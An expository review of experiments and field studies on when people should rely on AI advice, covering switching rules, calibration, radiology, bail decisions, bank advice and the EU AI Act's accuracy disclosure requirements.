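A person who sees both answers and then the truth finds out whether the AI was right even if they submitted their own answer, so they never have to switch just to test it. If the AI answers only the questions they hand over, they have to switch to learn how accurate it is. Suppose a person with a hit rate of 0.5 thinks the AI's accuracy is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7, which averages 0.45. For a single question, they should answer it themselves. With 100 questions to come, they should hand over ten as a trial, which lowers the expected number of right answers on those ten from 5 to 4.5. An AI with an accuracy of 0.7 gets at least five out of ten right 95 per cent of the time, and one with an accuracy of 0.2 does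 so 3 per cent of the time. Someone who used the AI for the other 90 questions only if it got at least five right in the trial would gain more than seven right answers on average.

### What agreement with the AI reveals

Often nobody ever learns the truth, but how often the AI agrees with a person can still reveal its accuracy. With two options and independent errors, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

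A = p_i · p_a + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_a),

which rearranges to

p_a = (A + p_i − 1)/(2p_i − 1).

A person who knows that they are right 70 per cent of the time, and finds that the AI agrees with them 62 per cent of the time, can work out that its accuracy is 0.32/0.40 = 80 per cent without being told any of the correct answers. They should therefore switch to the AI's answer whenever it disagrees with theirs.

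The method fails for someone who is only guessing, because any AI with independent errors will agree with them half the time. It is also imprecise for people who do somewhat better. For the person with a hit rate of 0.7, the agreement rate over 100 questions estimates the AI's accuracy with a standard error of 12 points, which is about as precise as checking the AI's answers against the truth on 11 questions.

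Overlapping errors are a bigger problem. If the same person and AI tended to make the same mistakes, they might agree 74 per cent of the time, and the formula would give the AI an impossible accuracy of 110 per cent. Overconfidence makes the estimate too low. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time but thinks the figure is 90 would conclude from 62 per cent agreement that the AI is right 65 per cent of the time. They would blame the AI for disagreements that come from their own mistakes and keep their own answers.

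### How much people learn from results

Biswas and colleagues gave people much better evidence than this. They had 240 Americans do three tasks in random order with the same AI assistant: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. On each question, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer, and their own if they had given one. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30 per cent of the grammar questions, 60 per cent of the travel questions and 90 per cent of the picture questions. Each task had ten questions, for a total of 7,200 trials. After each trial, people said how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time.

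To compare these beliefs with Bayes' rule, the researchers needed to know how firmly people held them at the start. They asked people how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who would go from 60 per cent to 64 after a right answer, or to 55 after a wrong one, holds the initial belief about as firmly as if it were based on ten observations.

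People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only 52 per cent as far as Bayes' rule required. This estimate comes from the 3,430 belief changes that passed the strictest checks on the hypothetical answers. Looser checks, which kept up to 6,560 changes, gave 47 to 49 per cent. Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement, because people had to guess how they would react to news they had not yet received. Random errors in those guesses would tend to make learning look slower than it was.

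With self-confidence held constant, a ten-point rise in expected AI accuracy raised the odds of handing a question to the AI by about 21 per cent. With expected accuracy held constant, a ten-point rise in self-confidence lowered those odds by about 14 per cent. Someone who would otherwise have handed over half the questions would hand over 55 per cent after the first change and 46 per cent after the second. Biswas and colleagues concluded that beliefs about the AI matter more than self-confidence, but the difference in size between the two effects is well within the margin of error. As in the lie-detection experiment, both effects are much smaller than the switching rule implies for people near a tie between their own answer and the AI's.

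People also differed in how accurate they expected the AI to be before it had answered anything. Expected accuracy was about eight points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested whether people learn differently from an AI's record than from a human's. They recruited 900 people and analysed 810, after dropping the fastest and slowest 5 per cent. Everyone saw the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. The researchers told one group that the sequences came from an AI predicting share prices, another that they came from a human doing so, and a third that they came from dice. After each sequence, people decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. They could earn 75 pence if they were right on one decision chosen at random.

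Half of the sequences were good records, with five or six successes, and half were poor ones, with two or three. People relied on a human forecaster 61 percentage points more often after a good record than after a poor one. The difference was 56 points for the AI and 30 for the dice. The gap between human and AI was not statistically significant when the researchers compared each person's average reaction, but it was significant in a regression on the individual decisions. The reaction to the dice was clearly much weaker in both analyses.

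People were wrong to react so weakly to the dice. A roll counted as a success if it beat a hidden threshold that stayed the same throughout a sequence. If all six possible thresholds are equally likely, even five successes in eight rolls put the chance of another at 60 per cent. A good learner would expect success after every good record but not after a poor one. Eight share-price predictions probably provide much less information about a forecaster, because daily price movements are close to unpredictable. So people learned most from the records that probably contained the least information, and treated the AI much more like a human than like a machine with a fixed chance of success.

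The order of the results should not matter if accuracy is constant, and it hardly mattered for the AI and the human. With dice, however, people were 14 points less likely to count on success when the successes came late in the sequence, as if they thought luck had to even out.

Finally, people learned how many of their own decisions had been right, and chose an AI's or a human's record for one last round. The researchers had arranged for the usual answers to be mostly right for some people and mostly wrong for others. Among those who had judged the AI's records, 65 per cent chose the AI again after good results and 47 per cent after bad ones. Among those who had judged only human records, 25 per cent chose a human again after good results and 12 per cent after bad ones, while most switched to the AI. People seem to have held the source partly responsible for their own results, about equally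 for AI and humans.

### When one task changes reliance on another

Many AI systems do several jobs, and their accuracy can differ greatly from one job to another. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about three points higher. In a simpler regression, the difference was four points. Using the three-point figure, someone who finished the picture questions expecting 85 per cent accuracy would begin the travel questions about 12 points more optimistic than someone who finished the grammar questions expecting 45 per cent.

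Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, since an AI that is good at one task is often good at others, and a person with no other evidence can reasonably use its record elsewhere as a clue. Carry-over is harder to defend once people have seen how the AI does on the task itself.

In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 participants played farmers who predicted how much water two invented crops needed from the sunshine, temperature and wind. The researchers made one crop easy by telling participants to focus on the wind and ignore the temperature, and gave no hint for the other. Participants studied 20 rounds that showed the AI's predictions and errors for both crops, then practised on ten more with feedback. In ten paid rounds without feedback, they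 decided separately for each crop whether to use their own prediction or the AI's, which they could not see. Pay fell with the size of the error, so the switching rule applies with average error in place of the chance of being right.

For some groups, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, and for others it made large errors on one. The table shows how often people used the AI for a crop on which its predictions were always the best possible. The two kinds of random variation are differences in the weather's effects that no one, including the AI, could predict.

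| Crop | Random variation | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small and constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large but rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small and constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large but rare | 71% | 82% |

Almost everyone should have used this AI every time. When it was good at both crops, its predictions were off by about 2.5 units, while people's were off by 8 or 9 on the easy crop and 12 to 14 on the hard one. When it made errors on the hard crop, people's use of it on the easy crop fell by 11 points in both settings. They had already seen 30 of its predictions for the easy crop, so those errors should have barely changed their view of how accurate it was there.

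Lower expectations explain only part of this. When variation was small and constant, people who had seen the AI fail on the hard crop also rated its advantage on the easy crop lower. When variation was large and rare, their estimates of its accuracy on the easy crop did not change significantly, but they still used it less. In the model, a person's choice depends only on p_e and p_i, so a change in behaviour without a change in either belief is evidence against the model.

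The rise from 71 to 82 per cent is more puzzling. It may be a contrast effect, in which the AI's poor performance on the easy crop makes its performance on the hard one look better. Erlei and colleagues had not expected the rise, and it appeared in only one of the two settings, so the finding needs to be replicated.

People did respond sensibly to an AI that was bad at the easy crop itself. Those who predicted better than the AI used it 10 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for those who predicted worse. On the hard crop, the AI's systematic errors reduced use among good and bad predictors alike. People may need some skill at a task before they can tell whether the AI is better at it than they are.

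### Reliance without feedback

When people get no feedback, they have to go by what they already think of a source. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, had 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles and estimate what percentage of each a human had written. Humans wrote ten of the articles, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote another ten, and the last ten began with human text that GPT-2 continued. After each estimate, students saw another estimate from GPT-4 or a fellow student and could revise their own. They learned the right answers only at the end.

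GPT-4's estimates and the students' were almost equally accurate, off by 27.9 and 28.1 points on average. But the students gave GPT-4's advice a weight of 0.59 and each other's a weight of 0.33. The best weight for an equally accurate source is 0.5, even if its errors are correlated with one's own, so the students relied slightly too much on GPT-4 and far too little on each other.

Advice from GPT-4 reduced the average error by about 3.1 points, compared with 1.4 points for advice from students. Fu and Hanaki attribute this difference mainly to the quality of GPT-4's advice, but the weight people gave the advice probably mattered more. Although good advice helped more than bad advice, whatever its source, the two sources differed in average quality by only 0.2 points, which can hardly explain why one group improved twice as much. The GPT-4 group also started with slightly larger errors, which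 left more to correct.

Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students in 2025 and added advice from experts in linguistics. Students gave the experts' advice a weight of 0.55, GPT-4's 0.51 and that of students from earlier sessions 0.32. The experts' estimates were off by about 31 points, more than GPT-4's 28, though the experts had no financial incentive to be accurate. The experts' title seems to have influenced the students more than their accuracy, which the students could not check.

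Students gave more weight to advice from the source, human or AI, that they expected to be better at the task, as a model based on p_e predicts. Using ChatGPT often in daily life made no such difference. Reliance did not change over the 30 rounds. Students' only evidence of the advice's quality was whether they agreed with it, and they either did not use that evidence or learned nothing from it.

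### Paying for advice of unknown quality

A fee makes people decide whether the AI is worth consulting before they see its answer. In their lie-detection experiment, von Schenk and colleagues told participants that the algorithm did better than humans on average, but not by how much. Its verdict cost a tenth of the prize, and fewer than a third of participants bought it.

The 2,040 participants were in four equal groups, and each person judged one statement. One group worked alone, one could buy the AI's verdict, and one received it free without asking. The fourth group could ask to buy it, but the researchers then told those who asked that it was unavailable and returned the fee. This let the researchers check whether buyers were better or worse judges than other people. Those who asked were right 49 per cent of the time, about the same as the 48 per cent for those who didn't.

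| | Followed the verdict | Followed it when it was "lie" | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the verdict | 88% | 85% | 58% |
| Had the option but did not buy | – | – | 47% |
| Received it free | 57% | 40% | 56% |

Buyers of the algorithm's verdict were right about 11 percentage points more often than non-buyers, which was worth 5.3 pence. The verdict cost 5 pence, so they gained almost nothing. The algorithm was 66.9 per cent accurate, so they could have expected to be right more often if they had always followed it. They overruled it in 12 per cent of cases, and it may also have done worse than usual on the 160 or so statements they judged.

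People who received the verdict free followed 87 per cent of "true" verdicts but only 40 per cent of "lie" verdicts. Some difference is reasonable, because the algorithm's accuracy figures imply that about 73 per cent of its "true" verdicts were right, compared with 63 per cent of its "lie" verdicts. Accusing someone of lying also cost the writer of the statement money, so participants may have cared about more than their own prize. A person who minds harming an honest writer needs more evidence before making an accusation.

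People bought the algorithm's verdict more often if they thought the algorithm was better than the average human or better than themselves, and less often if they thought many of its accusations were false. Their estimate of its overall accuracy made no significant difference. This broadly fits the model's emphasis on the gap between p_e and p_i, but the effects were small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the belief that the algorithm was better than oneself was associated with an increase of less than five percentage points in the chance of buying. People also stated these beliefs after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choice.

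### The option of saying "I don't know"

In all these experiments, people had to give some answer. Now suppose that a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents and declining to answer earns nothing. An answer with a probability q of being right is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 cents,

so it is worth submitting only if q is above one half. With other payoffs, q must exceed the loss from a wrong answer divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one. The person should still prefer the AI's answer to their own if p_e is greater than p_i, but should submit the better answer only if it passes this threshold. Attitude to risk matters again, because there are now three possible payoffs. A cautious person will decline some answers that are slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

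The option to abstain makes it more costly to overrate the AI. Suppose someone with a hit rate of 0.3 expects an AI to be right 75 per cent of the time, but it is right only 10 per cent of the time. They switch to the AI's answers expecting to gain 5 cents a question, and instead lose 8 cents on average. They would have lost 4 cents by keeping their own answer and nothing by abstaining. The option to abstain also makes it useful to disclose the AI's accuracy in more cases. If the AI is right 45 per cent of the time, disclosure is worth nothing to this person when they have to answer, because the AI is still more accurate than they are. When they can abstain, disclosure saves them a cent a question.

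*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer. Everyone faced the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in writing, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. Only some participants could consult it. In the last three experiments, some participants gained or lost 10 cents for each answer, as in the example above. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

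| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

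Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers and cut the share of right answers by about 40 to 75 per cent. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than using the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge.

If the percentages all refer to the full set of six questions, people who were paid for accuracy lost about 6 cents a question with the AI and about 1 cent without it, so both groups would have done better to decline every question. Even without the AI, people in experiment 2 who could lose money averaged 38 per cent confidence but declined only 21 per cent of the time.

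Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in abstention cannot be sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but participants did not know that. The researchers controlled p_a, while the decision to answer depends on p_e. Many people have seen chatbots answer film questions correctly, and stronger models did answer several of the study's questions correctly when the researchers tried them. In experiment 2, average confidence rose from 30 per cent without the AI to 76 per cent with it, and someone who is 76 per cent sure should answer. The participants' mistake was to trust this AI on these questions, and it is hard to say how unreasonable that was without knowing what experience they were relying on.

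The effect of payment suggests that belief is only part of the explanation. Paying people for accuracy gave them no information about the AI, yet in experiment 3 paid participants consulted it on 4.5 questions out of six, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and were right more often. Some unpaid participants had probably taken the AI's answer because it was easy, without considering whether it was likely to be right. In experiments 3 and 4, payment also made people with the AI more willing to decline, though they remained far less willing than people without it.

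Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, people who stopped saying "I don't know" would earn more.

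## Evidence from professional work and from pooled studies

Most people in these experiments were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Doctors, judges and bankers have years of practice and may have information about a case that the AI lacks. To tell whether they use AI well, we need to know whether they or the AI is more accurate alone, what they know about the AI's accuracy and their own, and how their decisions turn out. Hardly any study measures all of these.

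### Pooled experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Because the tasks were scored differently, the researchers expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is the difference in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

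| Experiments | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| People better alone | Same comparison as in the next column | +0.46 |

The last column uses the score that the switching rule would give someone who knew both accuracies. On average, people with AI scored below this, and the whole shortfall came from tasks on which the AI was better. On those tasks, people closed 58 per cent of the gap between themselves and the AI (0.74/(0.74 + 0.54)). This rough estimate is similar to the shares in the laboratory tests of stated accuracy.

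One of the pooled studies used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

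That may be true, but the pattern could partly arise without it. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people accepted 34 per cent of the good advice that contradicted them and 20 per cent of the bad. Suppose these rates are fixed, questions have two options and errors are independent. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, they end up at about 75 per cent, well below the AI. If the accuracies are swapped, they end up at 80 per cent, as good as the better source, because people who mostly keep their own answers lose little when those answers are better. This habit can't explain the bird result, though, where the AI helped people avoid almost half of their mistakes.

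Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. The agents collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35).

The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. Such experiments can show that an AI helped people, but not whether they would have done even better by always accepting its answer. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage and included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the newest models.

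In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Other arrangements may give better results. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they divided a task into parts, although this finding was exploratory. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of error.

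### Radiologists who had seen the AI's record

The most detailed medical study is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients and gave the probability of each of several conditions. For some cases the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that uses only the X-ray.

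These radiologists knew far more about their AI than most users do. They read about its performance on various conditions and how it compared with radiologists, looked at 50 examples of its output, and had to pass a comprehension test. Afterwards, only 16 per cent said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how reliably the AI and each radiologist gave higher probabilities to patients with a condition than to patients without it. The AI outperformed 78 per cent of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' assessments about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

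The average hides gains and losses that cancel out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two sources. They expressed each probability p as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the model that fitted best,

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (log-odds from own reading).

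An ideal reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20 per cent, and the AI's output is four times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent. If that evidence is entirely new, the chance should rise to 50 per cent, but with the estimated weights it rises to only 30 per cent.

The harm comes from treating the AI as an independent second opinion when its estimate comes from the same X-ray the radiologist has read. Giving the AI too little weight would make it less useful, but not harmful. Suppose that one patient in ten has a condition, and the AI reports a 30 per cent chance that this patient has it. On its own, that report is a reason to worry. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow that usually makes the AI report 60 per cent, a report of 30 should make them slightly less worried. A radiologist who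 ignores the overlap would become more worried instead.

The next table sorts assessments by how ignoring the overlap would distort the radiologist's response. The error is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the correct verdict, coded as 0 or 1.

| Adjustment if the radiologist ignores the overlap | Share of assessments | Effect of seeing the AI on average error |
|---|---|---|
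| Right direction, and no larger than it should be | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but larger than it should be | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

These radiologists had both reliance loss and discrimination loss. They moved towards the AI too little overall, and they often moved on the wrong cases. Telling them again how accurate the AI was would address only the reliance loss.

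Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give each case to either the AI or a radiologist, and seldom to both together. For one common finding, they assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. Even if a miss costs far more, radiologists should be involved in only about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's output.

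Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so a condition counted as present in this study if five experienced specialists gave it an average probability above one half. These verdicts could be wrong. The specialists had seen the clinical history and the AI had not, which put the AI at a disadvantage. The results held under several other ways of setting the verdict.

Nobody told the radiologists their own accuracy. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the same data to ask whether those who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI. Across 15 findings, radiologists were right 90.1 per cent of the time without the AI and 90.6 per cent with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained about half a percentage point more.

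We would expect this from the switching model, since its rule requires people to know p_i. But the evidence is fairly weak. The link was not statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses, including one with a finer measure of calibration. It is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching radiologists about their own accuracy would help them.

### Judges who override an algorithm

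In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 decisions by 62 judges on whether to release defendants before trial in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 12 per cent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention.

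Judges in this city have a narrow legal aim, which is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. But only released defendants can miss a court date or commit a new offence, so if a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out which was right.

Angelova and colleagues worked around this by using the court's shift system, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released more of them than others. For example, among defendants whose risk scores fall below some cutoff, one judge might release 80 per cent, of whom 14 per cent later commit misconduct, and another might release 90 per cent, of whom 16 per cent do. Extending the line through these two points to a release rate of 100 per cent gives a misconduct rate of 18 per cent, which estimates what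 would happen if the algorithm released the whole group.

The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If 85 per cent of defendants fall below the cutoff, the algorithm can release that group with a misconduct rate of 18 per cent. A judge who also releases 85 per cent but has a misconduct rate of 20 per cent has chosen worse. Without a fixed release rate, a lenient judge could look unskilled simply for releasing riskier people.

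Angelova and colleagues found that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and almost 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Both groups of judges used the information in the risk score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not consider. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

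A court can't let only the best judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably who the best ones are. The estimated shares allow for this imprecision. The method also depends on extending the line correctly and on judges caring only about misconduct. The results were similar with other ways of extending the line and with narrower definitions of misconduct.

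The judges would have trouble discovering their own mistakes, because they can learn that someone they released has been arrested again, but not that someone they detained would have caused no trouble. A judge who is too harsh therefore sees few failures and could easily conclude that the overrides are working.

Judges may also have reasons to follow a recommendation that are unrelated to its accuracy. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, a judge who followed the recommendation may get less of the blame. The switching model leaves out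 such consequences, so a judge who seems to trust the algorithm may only want to avoid blame.

### Bank customers and the source of advice

People outside a profession often receive an AI's advice through someone who works in it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the use of advice at one of Germany's largest savings banks. They trained an AI to predict whether borrowers would repay personal loans, and 27 bankers saw its risk ratings before giving their own recommendations. The bankers changed some of the AI's advice, but their recommendations were not significantly more or less accurate than the AI's.

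Next, 130 customers at two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans. They decided once without advice and once with it, and some received real payouts. One group heard that the advice came from an AI, a second that it came from a banker working with an AI, and a third that it came from a banker. The second and third groups got the same advice. The first two groups also learned how accurate the AI was.

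After adjusting for differences in the advice, customers' final decisions were 15.5 percentage points more likely to match it when it came from a banker working with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. On the four loans for which both groups got identical advice, 79 per cent of decisions matched it in the banker group and 68 per cent in the AI-only group. The effect was clear for riskier loans but not for safer ones. Hiding the banker's use of AI made no significant difference, so customers don't seem to have believed that a banker and an AI were more accurate together.

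In an online version with 87 people, both groups received the same advice and the same accuracy figure, 70 per cent. Final decisions matched the advice 71 per cent of the time with a banker involved and 65 per cent without. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to emotional trust in the adviser. People's expectations of each adviser's accuracy did not explain it. In the switching model, two advisers who are equally likely to be right should be equally persuasive, so the difference is weak evidence against the model as a description of behaviour.

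Following the advice helped customers, because both versions were right about seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were 45 per cent higher with the banker involved. The estimate uses the logarithm of payoffs, which gives a lot of weight to near-total losses, so average earnings probably rose by less. If the advice had been poor, the banker's involvement would have made customers worse off.

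### What records of real work leave out

Studies of people at work usually show what those people decided but not what they believed. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI reported at first, and 12 per cent by the second year.

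The fall could mean that the radiologists had come to think more highly of the AI, had become less sure of themselves, or had less time to question it. The number of scans each radiologist read per month almost doubled over the period. Any of these explanations would produce the same records, so we can't tell from the records whether the radiologists were relying on the AI too much.

Records also show whether a diagnosis was correct for only some patients. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54 per cent of later scans taken within 30 days. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. The figure excludes patients who had no second scan.

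Professionals may also override the AI for good reasons that don't appear in the data, such as a test result the AI hasn't seen. A doctor who overrides the AI only in such cases may be right to do so, even if less accurate than the AI on average. The clinical histories in the X-ray experiment show that such information can be valuable. But the bail study shows that people can also use extra information badly, so an override is not evidence that the professional knew something useful.

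### What users of real systems are told

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state how accurate those systems are. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires such a system to be accurate enough for its purpose, and its instructions for use to state its accuracy and how the developer measured it. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the accuracy users can expect, any known circumstances that could change it and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

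These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

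The instructions go to the organisation or professional that uses the system, so a hospital would receive the accuracy figure, but its patients might not. Yang and colleagues gave their bank customers the AI's accuracy to follow the European Commission's guidance on good practice. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure how accurate users are without the AI, although the switching rule depends on that figure as much as on the AI's accuracy.

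General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside these two articles because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. Their developers usually publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Like any test-set figure, a benchmark score is an average over a particular mix of questions, so it may not match the accuracy a user gets on their own questions.

A user's mix of questions is likely to differ from a benchmark's because people tend to ask for help with questions they find hard. Suppose a person is right on all easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones, while an AI is right on 80 per cent of easy ones and 70 per cent of hard ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the person scores 80 per cent and the AI 75, which suggests the person should keep their own answers. But if four in five of the questions they bring to the AI are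 hard, the person is right on 68 per cent of them and the AI on 72, so they should switch.

The standard used to judge answers can also change an AI's measured accuracy. In its developers' comparison with three radiologists, CheXpert beat all three on three conditions and two of the three on five. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their test was harder for the AI, because it used different patients and judged answers against those of specialists who had read the clinical history. A hospital that wants to know how an AI's accuracy compares with its doctors' has to test both on the same cases from its own patients.
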